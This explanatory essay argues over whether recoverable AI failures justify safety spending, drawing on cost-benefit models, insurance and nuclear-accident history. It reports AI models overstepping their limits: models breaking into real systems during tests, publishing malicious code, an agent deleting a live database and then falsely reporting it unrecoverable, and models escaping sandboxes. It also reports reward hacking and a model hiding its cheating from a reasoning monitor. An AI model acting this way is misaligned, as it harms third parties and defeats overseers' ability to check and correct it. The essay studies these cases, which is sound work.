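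The method starts from what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

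Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, a much higher threshold than Bostrom and Ćirković's. They take their probabilities mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over the next century at 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent for one from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17 per cent for the century, or 1.85 per cent for a decade. An American's chance of dying in such an event within ten years is therefore about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

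They next put together a package of measures, including vaccine prototypes, protective equipment, a network to look for new pathogens in wastewater, arms control and research on AI safety. It would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that it would lower the decade's risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's fewer than nine billion people, each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 points:

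0.00055 × 330 million people = 181,500 lives

181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

That is worth $646 billion today when discounted at 7 per cent a year for ten years, well above the cost of the package. The calculation uses the lowest official value for a life and the highest official discount rate, and it excludes everyone outside the United States. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. If the calculation also uses the department's main value for a life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

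The weak point is the 0.1 figure, which is a judgement and not a measurement, though it sounds modest. To make it plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a great many worlds like ours and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

AI also plays a smaller part in the package than the title of their argument might suggest. At most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion they itemise would go to AI safety and governance. On their cautious figures, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000. However, the AI estimate they borrow from Ord is for existential catastrophe, so a reader who thinks AI cannot cause one could accept everything else and still reject the AI spending. The main calculation shows that we needn't care about unborn generations to justify spending more on preventing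 catastrophes, but it doesn't show that recoverable failures are enough to justify it.

A footnote in the same paper does make that case for pandemics. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics about that bad have struck roughly once a century, which suggests a chance of 1 per cent a year. Lowering that chance to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures in the package would cost. Humanity recovered from COVID-19, and the calculation doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event. AI has no comparable record of disasters, so a similar calculation for AI has to start with an assumed probability.

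### A failure that kills ten thousand people

Suppose that many hospitals use the same AI system to set drug doses, and that each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a fault that kills 10,000 patients before anyone traces it. At $10 million a life, which is within the Department of Transportation's range:

0.01 × 10,000 deaths = 100 expected deaths a year

100 × $10 million = $1 billion a year

Halving the chance of the fault would save an expected 50 lives a year, worth $500 million. A testing programme that did this for $100 million a year would be excellent value by the standards governments apply to road barriers. Yet the disaster it would help prevent would not count as a global catastrophe even under Bostrom and Ćirković's definition.

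The answer is proportional to the assumptions. Halving the chance of the fault is worth $350 million a year at the department's lowest value for a life, and $825 million at its highest. The probability matters much more because we know much less about it. If the true chance of the fault is 1 in 10,000 a year, halving it is worth only $5 million, and the same programme is a waste of money. So the first premise needs some evidence, beyond a frightening story about hospitals, that the chance is not negligible.

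The programme would also be hard to defend politically. If the disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, fifty years would pass without one about 61 per cent of the time without the programme and about 78 per cent of the time with it. A finance minister who looked only at results would find it very hard to tell a programme that worked from one that did nothing, and would be tempted to cut both.

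### When rare disasters dominate

The hospital example involves one failure of one size, but real failures vary enormously. How much attention the largest deserve depends on how quickly failures become rarer with size. If the distribution has a heavy tail, rare and very large failures account for much of the total loss.

The Pareto distribution is the standard simple model of such a tail. It has a minimum loss, m, and an exponent, a, and the chance that a loss exceeds some size x is (m/x)^a. When a is greater than 1, the average loss is am/(a − 1). The part of that average that comes from losses larger than x is am^a x^(1−a)/(a − 1). Dividing the second expression by the first gives the share of expected loss that comes from events larger than x:

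share = (m/x)^(a−1)

The table applies this to events more than a thousand times the minimum.

| Exponent a | Proportion of events larger than 1,000m | Share of expected loss from those events |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 1 in 32,000 | 3% |
| 1.24 | 1 in 5,200 | 19% |
| 1.1 | 1 in 2,000 | 50% |

If the exponent is 2, a safety team can ignore thousandfold disasters and still account for almost all of the expected loss. If it is 1.1, the largest one in 2,000 failures accounts for half of the expected loss. A record of 500 past failures would then have a 78 per cent chance of containing none that large, and anyone who relied on its average would badly underestimate the danger.

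Of the losses for which researchers have estimated the exponent, cyber losses are the closest to AI losses. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) studied complaints to the French Gendarmerie, which polices mostly rural areas and small towns. Almost 61,000 of the complaints recorded a financial loss. Above about €10,000, the losses fitted an exponent of 1.24, so roughly a fifth of the expected loss in that range would come from cases above €10 million. But an older and more common estimator, applied to the same data, gave the equivalent of about 1.04, which would raise that share to about three quarters. The uncertainty range for this second estimate extended below 1.

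When the exponent is 1 or below, the formula fails because the average loss becomes infinite. Nobody can lose an infinite sum, so in practice the expected loss depends on the size of the largest possible loss. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, found exponents below 1 in most business sectors when they analysed a commercial database of cyber events from 2008 to 2020. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) illustrates such a tail. In its data, 85 per cent of events cost less than $2 million and 0.17 per cent cost more than $1 billion, but the average loss was larger than 90 per cent of individual losses. The proportions it reports imply an exponent of about 0.6 between $10 million and $100 million, and about 0.9 between $100 million and $1 billion.

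These databases probably overstate how common huge losses are, because the news covers them more often than small ones. Malavasi and colleagues had access to more than 132,000 events, but fewer than 3 per cent of the records included both a sum of money and the company details they needed.

Insurance claims avoid part of this problem. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search claims from 2020 to 2024 for events that had hit at least two organisations. They found more than 150 and counted the victims of each. Their exponent is 0.74 in the notation used here. They estimate that a $2 billion event occurs about every 4 years, a $20 billion event about every 28 years and a $200 billion event about every 206 years. Dividing each size by its interval gives roughly $0.5 billion, $0.7 billion and $1 billion a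 year, so the expected annual loss grows as the events get larger and rarer.

Henderson and colleagues find their results encouraging because the insurance industry has come through five natural disasters costing more than $100 billion in the past twenty years. The same curve can reassure an insurer, who wants to know whether it could survive the worst case, and alarm a safety planner, who wants to know where most of the harm lies. Neither should put much weight on the 206-year figure, though. Its standard deviation was 621 years, two distributions with thinner tails fitted the data about as well, and the number of victims is only a rough guide to the money lost.

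There is no usable estimate of the exponent for AI. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which grades severity from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 is worse than a grade of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the grades can't be used to estimate an exponent. *RiskNet* (2026) grouped 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents and found a heavy tail in the number of reports per incident. That number measures publicity, and a chatbot's rude remark can get more publicity than a fatal misdiagnosis. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes a way to price insurance for AI agents, but deliberately does not use records of cyber and software failures to estimate how often agents would cause claims. Treating the cyber exponent as a fact about AI would be just as rash as making that estimate.

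Even if AI harms do have a heavy tail, events short of extinction could still account for most expected deaths. When the exponent is exactly 1, every tenfold range of severity contributes the same expected loss. There are nine such ranges between ten deaths and ten billion, so events that kill fewer than a billion people would account for eight ninths of expected deaths. Even at 0.74 they would account for more than half. Those who put extinction first could dismiss these events only by giving extinction extra weight, beyond the number of people it kills.

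### Which harms AI safety covers

If recoverable failures justify safety work, it matters whether the field of AI safety counts them as part of its work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety broadly, as all work to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and call this the "Safety Conception". They contrast it with a "Catastrophic Conception", on which AI safety is mainly or only about catastrophic harm from future systems. They find this narrower view in the mission statements of several organisations and in much of the field's practice.

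They judge the two accounts by asking which definition would be better to have. A good definition should explain what the field's typical projects have in common, and using it should help to reduce harm. The catastrophic account does badly on the first test because most technical work consists of experiments on existing models and applies to many kinds of harm. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. On the second test, they argue that restricting the field to catastrophes would automatically give some useful projects lower priority and exclude some knowledgeable people from policy discussions. Researchers who study today's models would also have to explain how each result will carry over to future ones, which favors those who already worry about catastrophe.

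Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject the objection that a broader field would neglect the worst dangers. They argue that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it reduced more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect that it wouldn't.

Part of their case is true by construction. A community that chooses every project by how much harm it prevents will prevent more harm than one that chooses under a restriction, provided it can tell which projects prevent the most. In practice it often can't, and specialists may achieve more by sticking to one kind of danger. The phrase "on the merits" also doesn't specify how to count the merits. Someone who accepts Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives could fully adopt the Safety Conception and still fund only work on extinction.

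Published research was already much broader than the catastrophic account implies. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two large indexes of academic papers for terms such as "machine learning" combined with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential ones. After screening titles and abstracts and then reading full texts, they kept 383 and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, where systems go wrong because their data contain errors or unusual cases. The second largest dealt with the lack of ways to monitor systems, and the third with systems whose purpose their designers had misjudged. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, contained the few papers that discuss existential risk directly.

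The search terms helped to produce this pattern. "Robust" is an everyday word in statistics, so a search for it brings in many papers on noisy data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh ran their searches on 1 November 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, and concentrated on peer-reviewed work. They point out that this leaves out much of what AI companies publish, as well as the online forums where people discuss extinction at length. The review is good evidence that academics did plenty of work on ordinary failures up to 2023, but it is poor evidence of the balance in the whole field and does not measure the balance today.

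### Whether companies, courts and insurers would do the work anyway

An economist is most likely to attack the third premise. A company whose agent wipes a customer's database loses the customer. If the agent injures someone, a court can order the company to pay, and the company's insurer will want to see better checks before it renews the policy. Medicines, aircraft and banks already have regulators. If those who cause harm pay for it in full, they will spend on safety as long as it costs less than the harm it prevents, and taxpayers needn't contribute.

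This is right for much ordinary product harm. A shop whose website breaks knows whom to blame and can change supplier. Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models a less obvious form of market discipline in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*. Each firm in the model gives computing capacity to an AI agent, which can use it for useful work or divert it to an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the real problem. The agent's objective combines the firm's profit with a score for the unauthorised task. When agents divert more capacity, firms have less useful AI work to combine with human labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, and because profit is part of the agent's objective, the agent diverts less than it otherwise would.

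The discipline weakens when the agents' combined diversion raises the chance of a loss that hits everyone. Each investor takes that chance as given, because one firm's agents barely affect it. In an economy with one sector, firms can therefore install too much AI, and people would be better off if all firms cut back slightly at once. Pinter also gives a two-sector example in which firms install too little. The size of the problem is unknown. He based the numbers for the one-sector model on estimates from several AI models, not on measurements, and their central estimates implied that the shared risk adds little to diversion for now.

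Pinter finds that people aren't necessarily better off if all firms spend more on checking their agents while keeping the same capacity. Wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly undoes the benefit. People can be better off if all firms together shift a small amount of spending from new capacity to checking. A regulator can require this shift, which a single firm has no reason to make on its own.

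Most of the people harmed by the regional blackout are not customers of the company that built the AI system, so they can't punish it by switching to a competitor. They could sue, but they would have to show how much of the damage came from the model, how much from the utility that relied on it and how much from the missing maintenance record. If that is too difficult or expensive to prove, the victims bear some of the loss, and the company has no financial reason to prevent that part.

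Even a perfect court cannot collect more than a company has. Suppose that a firm worth $2 billion has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the owners can lose only their $2 billion, so their expected loss is $20 million a year. A safety programme that costs $100 million a year and halves the risk would reduce society's expected loss by $500 million a year but the owners' by only $10 million, so the owners would turn it down. The largest AI developers could pay for a bigger disaster than this firm could, but many companies that build products on their models are small.

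Insurance could close that gap if the firm had to carry cover for the full $100 billion, because the premium would then reflect the whole risk. But insurers find some AI risks very hard to cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, standard policies and exclusions, using insurers' public statements. Some insurers now expressly cover particular failures, such as a model whose accuracy declines over time. Older policies on cyber losses or professional errors were drafted without AI in mind, so they may or may not cover it, and some insurers are adding clauses that exclude it. What a policy would pay in a given case might differ from what its seller advertises.

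The hardest case for insurers is a fault in a model that many of their customers share. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance of a claim each year, can expect about ten claims a year, and if the claims are independent it will rarely see more than twenty. If all the customers depend on one model and fail together, the average is still ten claims a year, but the insurer will have 1,000 claims in one year out of a hundred, on average, and none in the others. Leung and colleagues consider this the only new limit on what insurers can cover. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but could not readily price a mistake by an AI provider that hit many companies at once.

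Such a fault could spread widely, because three model providers account for more than 80 per cent of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Most of the risk from AI agents falls under insurance policies that neither mention AI nor price that risk, so premiums don't yet encourage safety. In surveys the paper cites, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

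Trout and colleagues think ordinary insurers could offer billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if they cooperate. But they expect that covering attacks with weapons of mass destruction, the collapse of critical infrastructure or loss of control over a model will require special institutions, such as a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers, catastrophe bonds or government guarantees. In their worst case, $100 billion of direct damage could wipe out several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown and insurers abruptly withdrew, as they did from terrorism cover after 11 September 2001. Trout works for a company that insures AI and has an interest in this market's growth, which makes the report's conclusion that private cover is limited more persuasive.

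Insurers can also do safety work themselves. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the new hazards of electricity, and Trout and colleagues credit a project that pooled medical malpractice claims with helping to sharply reduce deaths. These examples suggest that insurance and safety work can support each other. An insurer that wants to charge careless developers more than careful ones needs tests to distinguish them, and a regulator needs the same tests. Somebody has to develop those tests before companies, courts and insurers can deal with recoverable harm, but a single insurer has little reason to pay for research that all its competitors can use. Insurance also mostly provides money after a disaster, which can pay to rebuild a power station but can't bring back the people who died in the heat.

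### Whether enough people already do this work

A donor might accept all four premises and still decline to fund work on recoverable failures because they think it is less neglected than work on extinction. When few people work on a problem, additional money can usually go to the easiest improvements. Companies already pay engineers to make their products reliable, and most of the papers in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review dealt with mundane faults. By contrast, Shulman and Thornley put worldwide spending on reducing the risk of a global catastrophe from AI at less than $100 million a year. Their figure is based on Ord's estimate of $10 million to $50 million for 2020, which is far too old to use for 2026, but the comparison may still hold.

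The objection has some force as a claim about where one donor's next dollar should go. It has much less against a government, which can fund both kinds of work and should keep paying for each as long as the next dollar buys more than a dollar's worth of safety. If another $100 million a year would halve the chance of the hospital disaster, the number of people already working on hospital software doesn't weaken the case for spending it, because the estimate of what the money achieves should already account for them. Crowding lowers that estimate, perhaps by a lot, but not to zero.

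Some recoverable harms have also been studied much more than others. There are hundreds of papers on noisy data, but a government couldn't learn from them what would happen if one widely used model failed in thousands of hospitals, utilities and banks on the same morning. Each company can see only its own part of such a failure, and few academics have access to the systems involved. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers and governments still have to develop, among other things, realistic scenarios for AI catastrophes, shared records of incidents, and research into how losses could pile up through a common supplier.

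## Whether small failures warn of large ones

No AI failure has yet killed ten thousand people, so anyone estimating the likelihood of one must work from smaller failures. Small failures could help predict larger ones if both have the same causes, or if minor accidents become common before a major one. They could also prompt people to make systems safer before anything worse happens. Enough small harms might together do irreversible damage without any single disaster.

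### Unintended failures on record

AI companies test a model's hacking skills with exercises in which it must retrieve a secret piece of data from a simulated network. In September 2026, Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during four such exercises, all from one outside partner. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. As is normal in these tests, they were also running without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic builds into its released products.

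The most alarming case was Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package before PyPI removed it, within an hour, and the model went on to enter a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, which had a similar name, then downloaded the company's user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model attacked outside systems but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

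In July Anthropic had described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later decided it had trusted those statements too much. Its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the exercise with stronger hints that the network was real. The model more readily admitted that it might do real harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that would have obliged them to stop, and had pursued the task recklessly. It found no sign that any of them had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they did.

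Mythos 5 also misbehaved when nobody had made a configuration error. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access, and in nine of 43 test runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

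Meta and Google have had similar cases. In August, CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* reported that one of Meta's models had hacked another organisation, and that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent testing company. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, also in a test that Irregular had set up wrongly. Gemini apparently recognised that it was in the wrong place and took no information. Google had not disclosed the episode because, according to one of its vice-presidents, "the model acted appropriately". Isolating the tests properly would have prevented these cases and all four of Anthropic's. But Anthropic also blamed the set-up at first, and changed its mind only after studying the models' actions more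 closely.

Agents have also caused damage for ordinary users. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the company Replit when it deleted his live database, even though he had told it to change nothing. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. He did restore it, so the incident is a good example of a serious but recoverable harm.

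A harm to one person is not recoverable if that person dies. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his despair over several months, and that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without anyone stepping in. OpenAI denies responsibility and has said that the chatbot urged him to seek help more than a hundred times. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, or 1.2 million of about 800 million people, had conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate doesn't measure how many of them the chatbot helped or harmed, but a fault that affected one in a thousand of them would reach 1,200 vulnerable people every week.

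The best-known public list of such events, the AI Incident Database, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford University's annual AI Index. It is hard to know what caused this 55 per cent rise, because far more people were using AI by the end of 2025 and more journalists were writing about it. The total also depends heavily on who is counting. *RiskNet* found more than 54,000 incidents in news reports.

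All these lists favour failures that somebody noticed and publicised. For example, *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor, covers three flaws that security researchers found and Google then repaired. But *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three companies in Anthropic's first disclosure hadn't noticed that a model had broken in. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the Opus 4.6 case from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad. The evaluator METR (2026) found no evidence of such hacking in an initial scan of its own tests. So companies that have searched thoroughly may have few undiscovered cases, but most companies that use agents have never checked.

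### Shared causes

The main reason to expect small failures to be evidence of large ones is that both can come from a system that meets the stated criteria for a task without doing what was intended. Developers train models partly by giving them tasks and having a program grade the results. Training then strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high grade. Suppose the instructions forbid restarting an application, but the grader checks only the final file. A model that restarts the application gets the same full marks as one that finds an honest solution. If the honest solution is harder, cheating earns full marks more often, so training gradually favours it.

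This example is close to one that Anthropic found in the training of Mythos 5, where the model reasoned that restarting was technically a violation but that the grading wouldn't show it. In most recent models, an automated search flagged between 2 and 3 per cent of late training episodes because the model had justified breaking a rule in a similar way. For Mythos 5, the justification in 42 per cent of the flagged episodes was "the tests won't check this".

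The grader can also be a person. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the chatbot had begun to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI traced part of the problem to a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that please them, and the model learned to give such answers. A far more capable system with the same fault might deceive an auditor because a clean report earns a high grade.

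There is some evidence that a remedy for small failures also helps with serious ones. Anthropic has built training tasks that are impossible to complete legitimately, where the model earns a reward only by accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early tasks of this kind and one without, and released the version without them because employees found it more usable. It now calls the omission a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers continued training a half-trained version of the model with a wider set of these tasks. They then tested it in twelve simulated scenarios that tempted it to break rules, for instance by publishing a malicious package. Its average score for biased reasoning was 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The training tasks had not included these scenarios, so the effect carried over to some extent, though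 the test was small and a model may behave differently outside a simulation.

The argument from shared causes is weaker when a failure requires an ability that present systems lack. Axios notes that AI would have to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown before humanity could lose control of it. A system that cannot resist shutdown produces no minor cases of resistance for engineers to study. For the same reason, MIRI expects lessons from weak systems to stop applying just when they matter most.

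Fixing visible failures can make the remaining ones harder to see. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model whenever a monitor found an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. With enough of this training, the model stopped writing down the intention but continued to cheat. In Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5, written reasoning also made failures harder to detect, without any such training. A monitor designed to catch reckless actions could read the model's reasoning, in which the model repeatedly wrote that the network was a simulation, and flagged about 1 per cent of what the model did in the PyPI incident. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

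Newer Claude models caused severe harm less often in a simulated copy of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, against about 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they can tell they are being tested. If training is responsible, work on small failures is helping, but if the models have only become better at recognising tests, the lower rates are worrying. Anthropic is cautious about its replication because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

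### Counting minor accidents

A different idea is that many minor accidents mean a major one is coming. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every accident causing a major injury, there are 29 that cause minor injuries and 300 that cause none. Safety managers drew these ratios as a pyramid and concluded that preventing minor accidents would also prevent deaths. If the pyramid applied to AI, the 362 incidents of 2025 would give an early estimate of disasters to come.

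Safety scientists have largely abandoned Heinrich's ratio as a general law. Fred Manuele, an American safety consultant, tried to check the figures and found that the original records no longer existed. Heinrich was also writing about groups of similar accidents. A worker who slips on the same oily step 330 times may well break a leg once, but a factory's record of slips is little help in predicting whether its boiler will explode.

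In 2005, an explosion at a Texas City refinery owned by the oil company BP killed 15 people and injured about 180. An independent panel found that BP had taken its improving rate of personal injuries as a sign that the refinery's processes were safe. Five years later, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, killing 11 people, on a day when BP managers were aboard to praise its seven years without a serious injury. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found that in Finnish construction, there tended to be more deaths when the rate of other reported accidents was lower. This may be because reporting was poorer when sites were more dangerous, and not because minor accidents prevent deaths.

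Anthropic's figures allow a rough version of the same check on three AI models. The table compares two kinds of minor misbehaviour near the end of training with the severe behaviour in the simulated exercise.

| Model | Training episodes flagged for arguing past a rule | Reckless or dishonest acts excused as "simulated", in certain computer tasks | Severely harmful action in the simulated exercise |
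|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 2.0% | 0.14% | about 80% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 0.21% | about 30% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 0.022% | about 30% |

Ranking the three models by their minor rule-breaking would have made Mythos 5 look the safest. The narrower measure, which counts the excuse Mythos 5 used in the real incident, correctly gives it a higher rate than Mythos 5.1 but still gives Opus 5 the highest. Three models are too few to settle much, and they trained on different mixtures of tasks, which affects both rates. Anthropic also writes that it is unclear how the mild cases relate to the severe one. Still, the result fits the view of Heinrich's critics that a total reveals very little, and that a minor failure is informative when it shares a mechanism with the major one. Early in its training, 0.65 per cent of Mythos 5's episodes in those computer tasks contained the "simulated" excuse, several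 times the rate late in training for any of the other models Anthropic measured. An engineer looking for that excuse would have had a useful clue that the total for all rule-breaking would have hidden.

### Learning from accidents

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped, and studies have found no clear evidence that it killed anyone. Yet the accident changed American nuclear power. A presidential commission investigated it, the regulator tightened its rules on operator training, control rooms and emergency plans, and the industry founded an institute to inspect its own plants. The station's other reactor, which was undamaged, stayed shut for more than six years.

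Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the cooling water. That reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and they found the open valve in time. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors wrote a memo warning that the same mistake at higher power could damage the core. Nobody passed the warning on to the operators at Three Mile Island, and the industry learned from the Davis-Besse incident only after the larger accident.

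The Chernobyl explosion of April 1986 also had precursors. Soviet engineers had seen fuel damage in a reactor of the same type near Leningrad in 1975, and tests at another plant in 1983 showed that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power. Secrecy kept most operators from knowing this. About 30 people died within months of the explosion, and a group of UN agencies later estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people could eventually die from the radiation. The Soviet Union modified its remaining reactors of that type, and within five months governments adopted treaties on reporting nuclear accidents and helping one another respond to them.

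OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, both times after much smaller events. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that in the summer the company halted frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The escape had led to a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. On 20 September another research model, working on a search task, found a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot outside. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that the company's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. However, the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* adds that the kill switch failed. OpenAI stopped training its latest models and said it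 expected to have to "hit pause" again, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

The second pause ended on 1 October, eleven days after the escape. OpenAI abandoned the training run and held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it, and cited aviation and nuclear power as examples to follow. By November it was training without any internet connection and had installed a system to halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026).

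For a company acting on its own, this is a quick and substantial response to an event that OpenAI considered less serious than the earlier escape. News of the Hugging Face attack also prompted Anthropic to search its own tests (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026), and that search uncovered the first of the Claude cases. Nuclear operators did not share lessons in this way between Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island.

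But the American nuclear regulator could keep a reactor shut without its owner's agreement. OpenAI decided for itself when to stop, what to repair and when to start again, and none of its competitors had to do the same. Sam Altman, its chief executive, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought agreement might be difficult. President Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". As long as disclosure is voluntary, the public depends on each company's view of what is worth disclosing. Google, for example, had judged that three break-ins were not worth disclosing.

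Some people in the industry think that only a disaster will lead governments to regulate AI properly. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, says the head of a leading AI company told him it would take a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and that this was the best case because the alternative was something worse. Russell has not named the executive, and he tells the story as a reason for alarm.

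The history of nuclear power gives less support than it seems to for the hope that a recoverable AI disaster would prevent worse ones. Three Mile Island caused no identifiable deaths but still transformed American nuclear regulation, so reform may not require a disaster as severe as Chernobyl. However, the Soviet Union drew few lessons from the American accident, and Chernobyl still happened, so a single disaster may not be enough. It helped in 1979 that the United States already had a regulator with the power to enforce what the commission investigating the accident had learned. Most governments have no such regulator for AI, and if a large disaster happened tomorrow, they might rush to ban the wrong thing. Giving a regulator that power now, and letting it act after minor accidents, would do much less harm than waiting for a large one.

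### Small harms that accumulate

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote *AI Safety for Everyone*, argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) that small harms could add up to a catastrophe as well as warn of one. She calls the familiar scenario, in which a very powerful system causes a sudden disaster, the "decisive" hypothesis. Under her alternative, the "accumulative" hypothesis, many AI-related harms that are not existential on their own interact and gradually weaken a society's institutions. A shock that a healthier society would have absorbed then causes an irreversible collapse.

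She illustrates it with a scenario in which manipulation, cyber insecurity, surveillance, loss of trust, economic upheaval and violations of rights all get worse together. How these harms interact matters more than how many there are. An electricity grid with spare capacity can lose one power line without anyone noticing, then a second and perhaps a third. But each loss puts more current through the remaining lines, and eventually the failure of a single ordinary line blacks out the region. Someone who investigated only that last line would learn very little about the cause. Similarly, fake videos might do limited damage to a country with trusted newspapers and courts, and much more to one where AI-driven fraud and surveillance had already discredited both.

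If Kasirzadeh is right, people who worry about extinction and people who worry about present harms are partly mistaken to quarrel, because reducing present harms would be a way to prevent extinction. The label "recoverable" would also be misleading, because harms that are each recoverable alone might together leave society unable to recover.

A sceptic can accept that harms from AI could accumulate but doubt that they would cause a permanent collapse, which the hypothesis requires and which Bostrom found hard to imagine. Many societies have had war, epidemic and economic ruin at the same time and recovered within a few generations. Slow harms also leave time to respond. Rich countries, for example, cleaned up their air and rivers over decades as the damage became obvious. The hypothesis is also hard to test, because almost any bad news about AI can count as a sign that the harms are accumulating.

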